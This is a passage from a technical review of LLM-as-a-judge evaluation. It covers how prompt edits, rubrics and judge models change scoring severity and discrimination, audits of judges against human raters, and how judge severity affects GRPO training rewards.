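The excess is the share of changed outcomes minus the average share that changed when Yorke reran the two prompts unmodified. Without this subtraction, noise would account for most of the apparent effect of the first two edits.

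The aggregate is stable because changes in opposite directions mostly cancel. Between the first two runs of the standard prompt, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other. This stability is therefore more useful to a developer who wants to know which model is better than to one who uses each verdict as a training label.

Ties in pairwise judging work much like thresholds on a rating scale. A judge declares a tie if it requires a large difference before naming a winner, or if it can't detect the difference. When the judge gave only a verdict, ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of outcomes. Of all tasks, 31.4% moved into a tie, 6.2% moved out of one, and 4.0% switched from one winner to the other. Most flips therefore came from the judge naming a winner less readily, not from a reversed preference. Putting accuracy first caused fewer flips than this but slightly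 more reversals (5.1%, against 2.0% in reruns), so that edit changed the order of some answers.

Yorke lacked correct labels for nearly all the tasks, so it is unknown which prompt was better. The verdict-only prompt was more repeatable, with only 5.6% of outcomes changing in a rerun, but that doesn't show it was more accurate. It also left out the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, so those omissions, rather than the lack of visible reasoning, may have caused the ties.

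### The choice of scale

A judge that gives an item 4 out of 5 may not give it 8 out of 10. Li and colleagues tested the effect of the scale with six language models and 12 graduate students, who all scored 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. Agreement between the average student score and the average model score, measured by the absolute-agreement ICC, was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

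The absolute-agreement ICC reflects severity and spread as well as discrimination, so this result does not show that judges discriminate best on a 0–5 scale. The models may simply have used that scale more like the students did.

The students also used the new scales, so the human reference changed too. The ICC among the six male students was 0.904 on the 0–5 scale but 0.836 on 0–10, so part of the weaker agreement on 0–10 may come from the students. The 0–5 scale had the highest ICC on only four of the six benchmarks, while 0–100 did best on judging whether sentences mean the same thing and 0–10 did best on answers to open-ended questions. With 25 items per benchmark, small differences are unreliable.

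Each model's scores differed across the three scales even after Li and colleagues rescaled them all to between 0 and 1. The average ICC between scales was 0.96 for moral choices but only 0.74 for the open-ended answers. Some of this disagreement is random, since the models ran at a temperature of 1.

### Rubric order, score labels and reference answers

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) kept a five-point scale but changed its presentation. It listed the score descriptions from 5 to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. The table shows some of the results on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers with human scores.

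| Judge | Change | Scores changed | Spearman correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Listed from 5 to 1 | 24% | 0.567 → 0.584 |
| GPT-4o | Random order | 23% | 0.567 → 0.595 |
| GPT-4o | Roman numerals | 17% | 0.567 → 0.575 |
| Qwen3-8B | Listed from 5 to 1 | 46% | 0.509 → 0.522 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random order | 35% | 0.509 → 0.483 |

Qwen3-8B changed nearly half of its scores when the order was reversed, but its correlation with human scores rose slightly. Li, Dou and colleagues recommend unusual formats such as descending order, but the evidence that these improve discrimination is weak. On FLASK, which also has human scores, descending order raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.553 to 0.575 and lowered Qwen3-8B's from 0.504 to 0.489. On two other sets, which used GPT-4.1's scores as the reference, it slightly lowered GPT-4o's correlation.

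Adding a reference answer had a larger effect. When the prompt included an answer that deserved a 5, GPT-4o changed about 46% of its scores on both datasets with human scores. In a single run without a reference, its correlation with human scores was 0.567 on BiGGen Bench and 0.553 on FLASK. Adding the reference and taking a majority vote over three runs raised these correlations to 0.605 and 0.634. The vote may have contributed to the gain, but a full-mark reference also gave consistently high correlations in single-run tests.

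Reference answers with lower scores were less useful. When shown an example that deserved a 2, for instance, several judges tended to score other answers near 2. An example can therefore change a judge's severity as well as show it what a good answer contains. The full-mark example improved how the judges ranked the answers without pulling nearly all the scores up to 5.

### Splitting criteria that most answers satisfy

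A rubric criterion cannot help to compare two answers if both satisfy it. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) address this in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. A language model reads a task and eight sample answers and writes a first rubric. Whenever more than two of the samples satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. One filter then removes criteria that largely repeat others, and a second removes criteria that favour the answers of a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over those of GPT-4o. The process stops after the filters have rejected too many new criteria. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

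More criteria help only if they make different mistakes. Under assumptions about the noise in the criteria's verdicts, Shen and colleagues show that

chance of preferring the worse answer ≤ exp(−½ · (wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw))

Here w holds the weights of the criteria, μ measures how strongly each criterion favours the better answer, and Σ is the covariance matrix of their errors. A larger fraction lowers the upper bound on the error rate. If seven equally useful criteria make independent errors, adding 13 more of the same kind multiplies the fraction by 2.9. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the same addition increases it by only 9%. The method therefore chooses weights that reduce the influence of overlapping criteria.

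Shen and colleagues tested the rubrics on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions, and on PPE, which has about 10,000 pairs that people had compared. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the judge preferred the right answer.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
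| Written from the task alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Refined, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Refined, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

The judge scores both answers in a pair with the same rubric, so a uniform increase in severity cannot produce these gains. They are evidence of better discrimination. The improvement over using no rubric appears with both judges and on both benchmarks.

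The table also shows that rubrics written without sample answers reduced accuracy by 10 to 16 points. On JudgeBench, accuracy fell below chance, which suggests either that some criteria favoured the wrong answer or that many pairs tied and counted as errors. If ties explain much of the drop, some of the later gain may come from having more criteria to break them.

The sample answers matter as much as the refinement. In the main experiment, half the samples came from GPT-4o and half from Gemini 2.5 Pro. When all came from GPT-4o, the refined rubrics' accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 73.3% to 62.3%. So GPT-4o improved as a judge partly because it got information from another strong model about what a good answer might contain.

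### Training with the refined rubrics

Shen and colleagues then used the rubrics as rewards to train two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 4,000 tasks from real chatbot conversations. They used a variant of GRPO, with GPT-OSS-120B judging whether each answer satisfied each criterion. During training, reward rose by about 160% for Qwen and 60% for Llama with the refined rubrics, but by only 10% to 20% with other rubrics.

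These percentages are weak evidence of which rubric trained the better model, because each rubric measures progress on its own scale. The refined rubrics are deliberately hard to satisfy, and severity alone can produce a much larger percentage gain. A model whose reward rises from 0.3 to 0.6 under a severe rubric gains 100%, while a model that starts at 0.8 under a lenient rubric can gain at most 25%, even if its answers become perfect.

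Tests on other tasks provide better evidence. The models trained with refined rubrics scored highest overall on BiGGen Bench, with 82.8% for Qwen and 71.1% for Llama. On difficult medical conversations from HealthBench, this training raised Qwen's accuracy score by 5.5 points and its completeness score by 12.5. Both benchmarks also use detailed rubrics, so they may favour models that have learned to cover many specific points. The results still make it unlikely that the refined rubrics were merely harsher.

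### Locked checklists and recalibrated scores

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, changed the rubric and explicitly corrected for severity. Their system, RULERS, turns a human rubric into a checklist that stays the same for every answer. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence from the text that a program can check. A regression then combines the item scores into one number, and a monotone map adjusts these numbers to match the distribution of human scores. The researchers fitted the regression and the map to 200 answers with human scores and tested the system on other answers.

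The RULERS paper compared its method with a judge that only read the rubric and gave a score. It also applied the same regression and map to that judge's scores, to measure how much the final correction contributed. The table shows quadratically weighted kappa with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Material | Simple scoring | Simple scoring, recalibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
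| English learners' essays | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |
| Text written from data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

Recalibration alone accounts for about a third of the total gain on the two sets of essays and slightly more than half on the other material. Hong and colleagues report no rank correlations, but the last two columns come close to providing them. Weighted kappa can be written as

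κ = 2 · covariance / (variance of judge's scores + variance of human scores + squared difference between the means)

When the two sets of scores have the same mean and variance, this measure equals the Pearson correlation. Since recalibration gives both systems' scores roughly the same distribution as the human scores, the rise from 0.541 to 0.708 must mostly reflect better discrimination between essays. The smaller gains on summaries and text written from data could be due to chance.

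The better ordering may not come entirely from the judge. The regression for simple scoring received one score per answer, while the one for RULERS received several and could learn from human examples how to weight them. A fairer test would give an ordinary judge's scores on separate criteria to the same regression. It is also unclear which part of the checklist procedure helped. When Hong and colleagues removed either the fixed checklist or the evidence, kappa fell on all four kinds of material, but for the argumentative essays it fell by only about 0.03, less than the standard errors of the reduced versions.

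### Reversing a criterion

These gains depend on the judge applying the criteria it receives. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this by reversing the meaning of medical criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations while keeping the answers fixed. An answer that passes a criterion should fail its opposite. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, changed its verdict as expected in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's.

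Some of these failures may come from the reversed criteria, which another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote. For example, if the original criterion requires the correct dose of a drug and the reversed one requires an incorrect dose, an answer that mentions no dose should fail both. The flip rate also does not separate leniency from severity, because a judge that passes both versions gets the same rate as one that fails both.

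In a second test, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write one answer that satisfied it and one that violated it. The judge changed its verdict as expected in 37.7% of 493 pairs. If the answers satisfied and violated the criterion as intended, Youden's J for the judge is at most 0.38, because J is the share of pairs with both verdicts right minus the share with both wrong. This is direct evidence of poor discrimination, but only for one small, older model.

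The researchers also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criteria, without the answers, and it did better than chance. They consider this a warning sign, but the same result could occur with a perfect judge, because some criteria are harder to satisfy than others.

### Edits with evidence of better discrimination

Three of these edits have improved the ranking of answers, as measured against an outside reference: adding a full-mark reference answer, refining criteria using strong sample answers, and, for essays, scoring a fixed checklist and learning from human scores how to combine the results. Each gives the judge, or the formula that combines its scores, new information about what good work looks like. Synonyms, line breaks and score labels add no such information, and their effects on correlation with human scores were small or inconsistent. The evidence for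 refining criteria is the most relevant to GRPO, because Shen and colleagues compared answers to the same task, as GRPO does. The correlations for reference answers and checklists pool answers to many tasks, so they may partly reflect the judge's ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones.

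## Audits of LLM judges as raters

Switching to another judge model can make scoring harsher even if the prompt stays the same. Audits measure the size of these differences by giving several judges the same prompt and material, then comparing their scores with one another and with human scores. In Sunkavalli's audit of essay scoring, the judges' severities differed by as much as 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

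### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

The study used 977 Brazilian practice essays for a national high school exam, which awards up to 200 points on each of five criteria. The other 1,400 essays came from four sets of English school essays, each with scores from two trained raters. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting any scores, then had 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen score each essay three times. One model became unavailable before it could score the English essays, so those had 11 judges. The judges had to return their scores without writing any reasoning. The study took about 110,000 calls and cost about $460.

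The table shows six of the judges on the Brazilian essays. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the error that would remain after shifting each judge's scores by a constant to correct its average.

| Judge | Average difference from human scores | Correlation with human scores | RMSE | RMSE after a constant correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 | 180 |
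| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 | 163 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 | 161 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 | 158 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 | 153 |

Eleven of the 12 judges were harsher than the human reference. That reference is weak because it consists of one score per essay from unidentified raters on essay-correction websites. However, a different reference would shift all the judges by the same amount and leave the 219-point spread between them unchanged.

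A judge's severity is a poor guide to how well it discriminates. Opus 4.6 and Nova Lite were almost equally severe, but of the 12 judges, Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation with the human scores (0.56) and Nova Lite the lowest (0.47). More severe judges had slightly higher correlations overall, but with so few judges this relationship (about 0.35) could easily be due to chance.

Trained people differ much less in severity than the judges do. On each English set, the two raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will naturally have a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. By that measure, the judges' severities varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'.

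LLM judges also differ widely in severity outside essay scoring. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, five judges differed in leniency by up to 1.10 logits. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models check answers to difficult questions against the known solutions. The models were similarly accurate, at 96.5% on average, but the share of their errors that were false passes (wrong answers marked correct) differed by up to 56 percentage points. A more detailed prompt changed that share by 29 points. These shares are imprecise because a judge with average accuracy made only about 21 errors in 600 answers.

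### How much of the error is severity?

Sunkavalli divided the variance of the Brazilian scores into its sources.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Differences between topics | 3.5% |
| Judges' overall severity | 16.7% |
| Severity that depends on the topic | 1.0% |
| Judge-specific disagreement about individual essays | 14.3% |
| Variation between repeated calls | 7.8% |

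The last four sources come from the judges, and overall severity makes up about 42% of their total. A constant correction for each judge removes this severity. Averaging repeated calls reduces the variation between calls, much of which came from the temperature of 0.7. Neither remedy affects the 14.3% that comes from judges disagreeing about particular essays.

The share for essays reflects what the judges' scores have in common, which may not be essay quality. The figures imply that two judges' scores, averaged over three calls, correlate at about 0.77, well above any judge's correlation with the human scores. The judges may share some errors, and the human scores certainly contain their own errors.

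Severity accounts for about 60% of the squared error of Sonnet 4.6 but only 3% of that of Llama 3.3 70B. After a constant correction, the most severe judge has the smallest error of all 12, and the only lenient one has the largest.

### Calibration with anchor essays

To test whether a developer could make this correction in practice, Sunkavalli drew anchor essays at random, estimated each judge's average difference from the human scores on them, and subtracted it from the judge's scores on 400 other essays. Sunkavalli added this exploratory test after the pre-registration. The table shows the average RMSE of the 12 judges over 200 repetitions.

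| Correction | Anchor essays | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Constant | 10 | 167 |
| Constant | 30 | 162 |
| Constant | 100 | 160 |
| Linear | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile | 100 | 178 |

Most of the benefit came from the first ten essays. With 100 essays, the constant correction removed about 30% of the average squared error, so severity was a large part of the judges' error but not most of it. The rest came from judge-specific disagreement, differences in spread, random variation and errors in the human scores. A judge that gave every essay the average human score would have had an error of about 180 points, the standard deviation of the human scores, so an error of 160 is only a modest improvement.

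The equipercentile correction replaces each score with the human score at the same rank in the distribution. Sunkavalli attributes its poor result to overfitting, but it would do badly even with unlimited anchor essays. When two sets of scores have the same mean and standard deviation σ, and their correlation is r, the RMSE between them is

RMSE = σ√(2(1 − r))

With σ = 180 and r = 0.52, this is about 176. The linear correction does better because it pulls uncertain scores towards the average.

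The best correction therefore depends on its purpose. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) provides a fixed set of 32 anchor conversations and recommends matching a new judge's mean and standard deviation to those of the human scores. This makes the two distributions comparable without changing the judge's correlation with the human scores. But when that correlation is low, matching leaves larger errors in individual scores than a correction designed to minimize those errors.

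An uncalibrated judge can wrongly fail many essays when a pass mark is applied to its scores. On one English set, Sunkavalli set the mark at 4 out of 6 and used one trained rater's scores as the reference. The median judge wrongly failed 66% of all essays, compared with 4% for the other trained rater.

### Severity changes with the material and the wording

A correction estimated on one kind of material may not work on another. Llama 3.3 70B was lenient on the Brazilian essays, but its scores on the English ones were lower than the human raters' by an average of 19% of the scale. Sonnet 4.6 was the most severe judge in Portuguese but the sixth most severe of 11 in English. The two collections differ in language, genre, rubric and raters, so the audit cannot identify the cause.

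Sunkavalli also had the judges score some of the essays with a reworded rubric. In Portuguese, the order of the judges from lenient to severe hardly changed, with about 5% of pairs of judges swapping places. In English, about 22% of pairs swapped, which failed the study's standard for stability. Asking for one overall score instead of five criterion scores on the Brazilian essays made some judges harsher and others more lenient, by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores.

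Severity can also depend on the quality of the essay. Sunkavalli found scale compression that survived a check for regression to the mean on two of the four English sets. On those two sets, all 11 judges showed compression, while a comparison of the two human raters sloped in the opposite direction. When judges compress the scale, a constant correction leaves weak essays scored too high and strong essays scored too low.

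A judge can match a person's overall severity but differ on individual criteria. *Judging the Judges*, a conference paper on school writing, found that a language model was about as severe overall as a human expert, but more lenient on the development of ideas and harsher on language conventions.

Sachdeva and Boudol found larger differences of this kind when nine language models answered ten questions about the hatefulness of social media comments. Here a high score means a more hateful comment, so a "severe" rater is reluctant to call a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median human rater, from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, meaning that they called comments hateful more readily.

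That was true overall but not for every question. The models were especially likely to label a comment as hate speech, but generally unlikely to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. For one comment about violence against disabled people, about 88% of both the human raters and the models called it violent, but 75% of the human raters and only 11% of the models called it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models interpret the most serious questions more literally.

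The models' severity also depended on the group a comment was about. All nine rated comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than their other ratings predicted, while most rated comments about gay people as hateful less readily.

Reversing the order of the first eight questions, so that the genocide question came first and the general sentiment question came eighth, made most models less likely to give hateful ratings. The change was statistically significant for four models. For GPT-OSS-120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers fell by almost half.

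Across 33 models, severity had a correlation of 0.52 with a general capability index. Sachdeva and Boudol mention better judgment of nuance as one possible reason. A higher severity estimate cannot confirm this explanation, because a model that was only more reluctant to condemn anything would get the same estimate.

### New versions of the same judge

Providers regularly replace their models, and a new version may be more or less severe than the one it replaces. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays. Kappa here is quadratically weighted and averaged over the five criteria.

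| Change of version | Change in average score | Correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

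All five changes in severity were larger than chance would produce. Kappa also changed in four of the five cases, which refuted Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which severity would change while kappa stayed the same.

The correlations, however, never changed by more than 0.03. After accounting for harshness, Sonnet 4.6's scores followed the human scores at least as closely as Sonnet 4.5's did, but a developer who looked only at kappa would conclude that Sonnet 4.6 was a much worse judge. Similarly, Nova 2 Lite's greater leniency probably explains most of its apparent improvement over Nova Lite.

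If a school switched its essay grader from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 without recalibrating, its students would seem to have gotten worse by 133 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation. Calibrating each version on 100 anchor essays removes this false decline on average, though the correction would typically be off by 6 or 7 points in a single case.

A small regular check can detect such shifts. When both versions scored the same 20 essays, a paired t-test detected each of the four largest changes at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in about 5% of cases. Detecting the 19-point change in Opus took about 100 essays. Kappa detected the 133-point change in only 77% of samples of 20 essays, and a change in kappa doesn't show whether the judge has become harsher or more lenient. Sunkavalli accessed all the models through one hosting platform, so some of the shifts may come from changes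 in how the platform ran them.

### Predictions that failed

Since severity lowers kappa, correcting for it might change which judge ranks highest. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half of the Brazilian essays, subtracted it from the scores on the other half, and ranked the judges by kappa again. Sixteen of the 66 pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029, far below the 0.107 that chance could produce across so many pairs. The audit therefore did not show that severity changes the ranking, but it did not rule this out either, because it could detect only reversals larger than about 0.11.

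Differences in severity also had little effect on model rankings in *GIM*, where the five judges ranked the models nearly identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.996. Once corrected for leniency, any single judge placed a new model within three ranks of where the full panel placed it. Judge-specific disagreements about individual answers largely cancel when scores are averaged, as the flips on Arena-Hard did.

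On three of the four English sets, even the best judge's RMSE was larger than the RMSE between the two human raters. This contradicted another prediction, that the best judge would be as accurate as a trained rater.

When LLM judges and people scored the same English essays on the same criteria, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli's first comparison had made the judges seem slightly worse, but it compared their halo on Brazilian essays with human raters' halo on English ones. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the judges' halo, from a median residual correlation of 0.31 to 0.16.

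### Agreement on a scale that does not work

Audits can also find problems that measures of severity and agreement miss. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, the models judged whether a comment called for violence by choosing one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76), but the category thresholds were out of order, so the five answers did not work as five steps of one scale.

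Human raters had also struggled with some of these questions. The five answers about genocide had already been reduced to two in the dataset because the human thresholds were faulty. The models agreed with one another less on genocide, with an alpha of 0.55. But on the violence question, several judges used a poor scale in the same way, so a developer who checked only their agreement would keep the scale.

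### Cases that stay hard to judge

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) asked whether people and language models have trouble with the same cases after accounting for differences in severity. Eight people and 17 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters scored 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Cong and colleagues fitted one many-facet Rasch model to the human scores and another to the language models' scores. For each summary and criterion, they averaged the absolute differences between the actual scores and those the Rasch model predicted, and called this average the residual hardness.

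| Comparison | Correlation of estimated quality | Correlation of residual hardness |
|---|---|---|
| All people and all language models | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| All people and the seven largest models | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Three experts and the seven largest models | 0.69 | 0.09 |

The experts and the larger models agreed fairly well about which summaries were good, but hardly at all about which were hard to judge. They differed most on consistency, meaning whether the article supports every claim in the summary. A judgment counts as hard here if its residual hardness is above the overall median for that group of raters. By this measure, 75% of the consistency judgments were hard for the language models and 51% for the people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Checking claims against the article may be the difficult part for small models, while people may disagree more about what makes a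 text coherent.

The low correlations probably exaggerate the difference. Each human value averages at most eight scores, and the resulting noise lowers the correlations. Residual hardness also measures departures from the Rasch model's predictions rather than mistakes, and some of those departures may come from differences in discrimination. The gaps between criteria are stronger evidence, and they remained when Cong and colleagues excluded the raters who fitted the model worst.

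Cong and colleagues suggest sending cases that are easy for people but hard for language models to human reviewers. Their classifier, which used the text and features such as its length, identified these cases with an AUC of only 0.63.

### Human raters also differ in severity

Most audits use human scores as the reference, but those scores depend on who gave them. *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) places ten language models and two certified human raters on one scale. All 12 scored 120 Chinese texts, written by 30 American college students, from 0 to 6. One of the human raters had first given the models instructions and examples with scores. The table shows six of the 12 raters.

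| Rater | Severity in logits | Infit |
|---|---|---|
| Human rater 2 | −0.81 | 0.60 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | −0.37 | 1.36 |
| Human rater 1 | −0.20 | 0.58 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.25 | 1.22 |

The two human raters differed in severity by 0.6 logits, twice the difference that Jiao and colleagues consider negligible. ChatGPT 3.5 therefore looks harsh compared with one of them and slightly lenient compared with the other.

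The two most severe language models had very different fit values, with Gemini 2.0's ratings noisier than expected and o1's less noisy. The human raters had even lower values, which Jiao and colleagues interpret as a possible sign of central tendency, though good discrimination could also explain them.

The estimates are rough because they come from only 30 students and four writing tasks, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The published version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), warns against using the results to rank the models.

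Differences between human raters can also distort comparisons of AI systems. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalyzes scores that 15 people gave to news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models, in an OpenAI study. The raters gave many 7s, the top score, and their agreement (weighted kappa) ranged from 0.31 to 0.50 across criteria. The paper uses a version of the many-facet Rasch model with separate category thresholds for each rater, which can correct for overuse of the middle scores as well as for severity.

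T5 had the highest average score of the language models. After the correction, two smaller models that OpenAI had trained with human feedback overtook both T5 and the human-written summaries. One of the two rose partly because its raters had been harsh. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the result as a proof of concept. They fitted a separate Rasch model for each source because they could not estimate a joint one, so the corrected scores may not be on a common scale.

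Testing a reasonable judge against lenient human labels can make it look harsh. The correction can remove differences among the human raters, but if all of them are lenient, the corrected labels will be lenient too.

### From different judges to different prompts

None of these audits shows what happens when a developer tells one judge to be stricter. Models differ in size, training and much else, so even a strong link between severity and accuracy across models would not show that making one model harsher changes its accuracy. The audits included a few prompt changes, such as Sunkavalli's reworded rubrics and Sachdeva and Boudol's reordered questions, but the published results for these cover severity and not discrimination.

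The Rasch models in these studies also give every judge the same discrimination, and misfit statistics are a poor substitute for estimating it. In Sunkavalli's data, infit values ranged from 0.11 to 0.78. Sunkavalli attributes these low values to halo rather than very precise judging, because each judge's five criterion scores moved together, while the model assumes they are independent. The audit therefore checks its severity estimates against simple averages, which put the judges in the same order.

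*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses a model that does estimate discrimination, for judges that choose between two answers, A and B. In its simplest form,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a · q + b + random error

Here p is the probability that the judge assigns to A, and q is the direction and strength of the panel's shared preference. b is the judge's general tendency to choose A, and a is its discrimination. But because q comes from the judges, a high value of a may only mean that a judge shares the panel's mistakes.

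## How severity and discrimination affect reinforcement learning

A judge's scores affect a trained model only through the updates that the training algorithm computes from them. In GRPO, a change in severity can leave every update exactly as it was. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, give the formula that GRPO applies to each answer's reward r:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

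The group is the set of answers that the model has just written for one task, and A is the answer's advantage. Training makes an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, with a stronger effect the further A is from zero.

### What training ignores

Suppose a harsher judge prompt changes every reward from r to ur + v, where u is positive. The group's mean becomes u × mean + v, and its standard deviation becomes u × SD. The new advantage is

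A′ = (ur + v − u × mean − v) / (u × SD) = (r − mean) / SD = A

In the example of eight answers, the good answers scored 9, 8, 8 and 7 under the original prompt. If these were four answers to one task, their advantages would be 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Prompt A's scores, which are three points lower, give the same advantages. Doubling each original score's distance from 10 gives scores of 8, 6, 6 and 4, and the advantages are again the same. GRPO would therefore make the same updates in all three cases.

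The constant v can differ from task to task, because each group contains answers to only one task. If a judge is two points harsher on chemistry than on history, that difference would distort a comparison of average scores, but it would not affect these updates.

Some versions of the algorithm, such as the one described in *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), subtract the mean but leave out the division. A constant shift in the scores still cancels, but a judge that halves all the differences between them also halves the updates.

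Some changes in scores affect GRPO even when they keep the answers in order. Prompt C gave the same four answers 3, 1, 1 and 1, so their advantages are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Training now lowers the probability of two answers that it previously left alone, and treats them the same as the worst of the four.

Choosing the best of n answers depends only on how their scores rank them, so changing the scores leaves the winner the same if it preserves the order and creates no ties, even if some scores change more than others. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n selection, whatever the distances between its scores.

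Some developers avoid absolute scores. In Jia and colleagues' system, the judge compares each answer with another from the same group and rates the difference from −2 to 2 on each criterion. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) arranges 16 answers in a ring and has the judge compare neighbours, which takes 16 calls instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. The resulting forced ranking ensures that the rewards in a group are never all equal. But it also gives different rewards to equally good answers, which risks training the model on noise.

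### Where severity comes back

Severity matters again when training uses a fixed cutoff, just as it matters when a judge filters data. Jia and colleagues use some automatic checks, such as word limits, as hard gates, and a developer could use a judge's verdict the same way.

The rule for combining criteria can also work like a cutoff. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares the usual weighted sum with a rule that gives credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. If four criteria have equal weights, an answer that meets three of them gets 0.75 under the weighted sum and 0 under the stricter rule, the same as an answer that meets none. The stricter rule lowers scores and creates ties, but it changes more than severity because it also stops a model from making up for a missed critical requirement by meeting several easy ones, as it can under the weighted sum.

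Severity can also matter when the judge's score is only one part of the reward. Suppose the judge gives two answers 0.9 and 0.7, and a separate bonus for brevity adds 0.1 to the worse one. The better answer still wins, 0.9 to 0.8. Subtracting 0.3 from both of the judge's scores leaves that margin unchanged, but a prompt that compresses them to 0.45 and 0.40 makes the worse answer win, 0.50 to 0.45. The division in GRPO doesn't correct this, because it happens after the rewards are added. *JudgePanel* (2026), a paper on training a judge, uses a variant of GRPO that standardizes each reward before adding them, so a reward's influence no longer depends on the width of its scale.

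If the developer multiplies the judge's score by another reward, even a constant shift in the judge's scores can change the order. For example, suppose two programs pass 50% and 60% of their tests and get 0.9 and 0.8 from the judge. Their products are 0.45 and 0.48, so the second program ranks higher. If the judge takes 0.5 off both scores, the products are 0.20 and 0.18, and the first program ranks higher.

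A judge that gives every answer in the group the same score has no influence on the ranking. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) combines a judge's score with a check of whether a plan works when executed, and proves that when the judge's scores are all equal, the combined reward ranks the answers by execution success alone.

Finally, a judge can be harsher on some kinds of answer than on others. If a strict prompt takes two points off short answers and none off long ones, a short answer that deserved an 8 scores below a long one that deserved a 7. Standardizing the rewards within a group that contains both doesn't remove this difference. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point in its analysis of GRPO that standardization keeps the pattern of rewards within each group, so a judge influences the trained model by changing which answers it favours.

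### Pass/fail rewards and J/σ

When the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, severity and discrimination combine in one simple expression. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives it by treating each task as a choice between good and bad answers.

H and F are again the shares of good and bad answers that pass, and q is the share of all answers that pass. The standard deviation of a pass/fail reward is σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, a good answer has an expected advantage of (H − q)/σ and a bad answer has (F − q)/σ. Subtracting one from the other gives

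expected advantage gap = (H − F) / σ = J / σ

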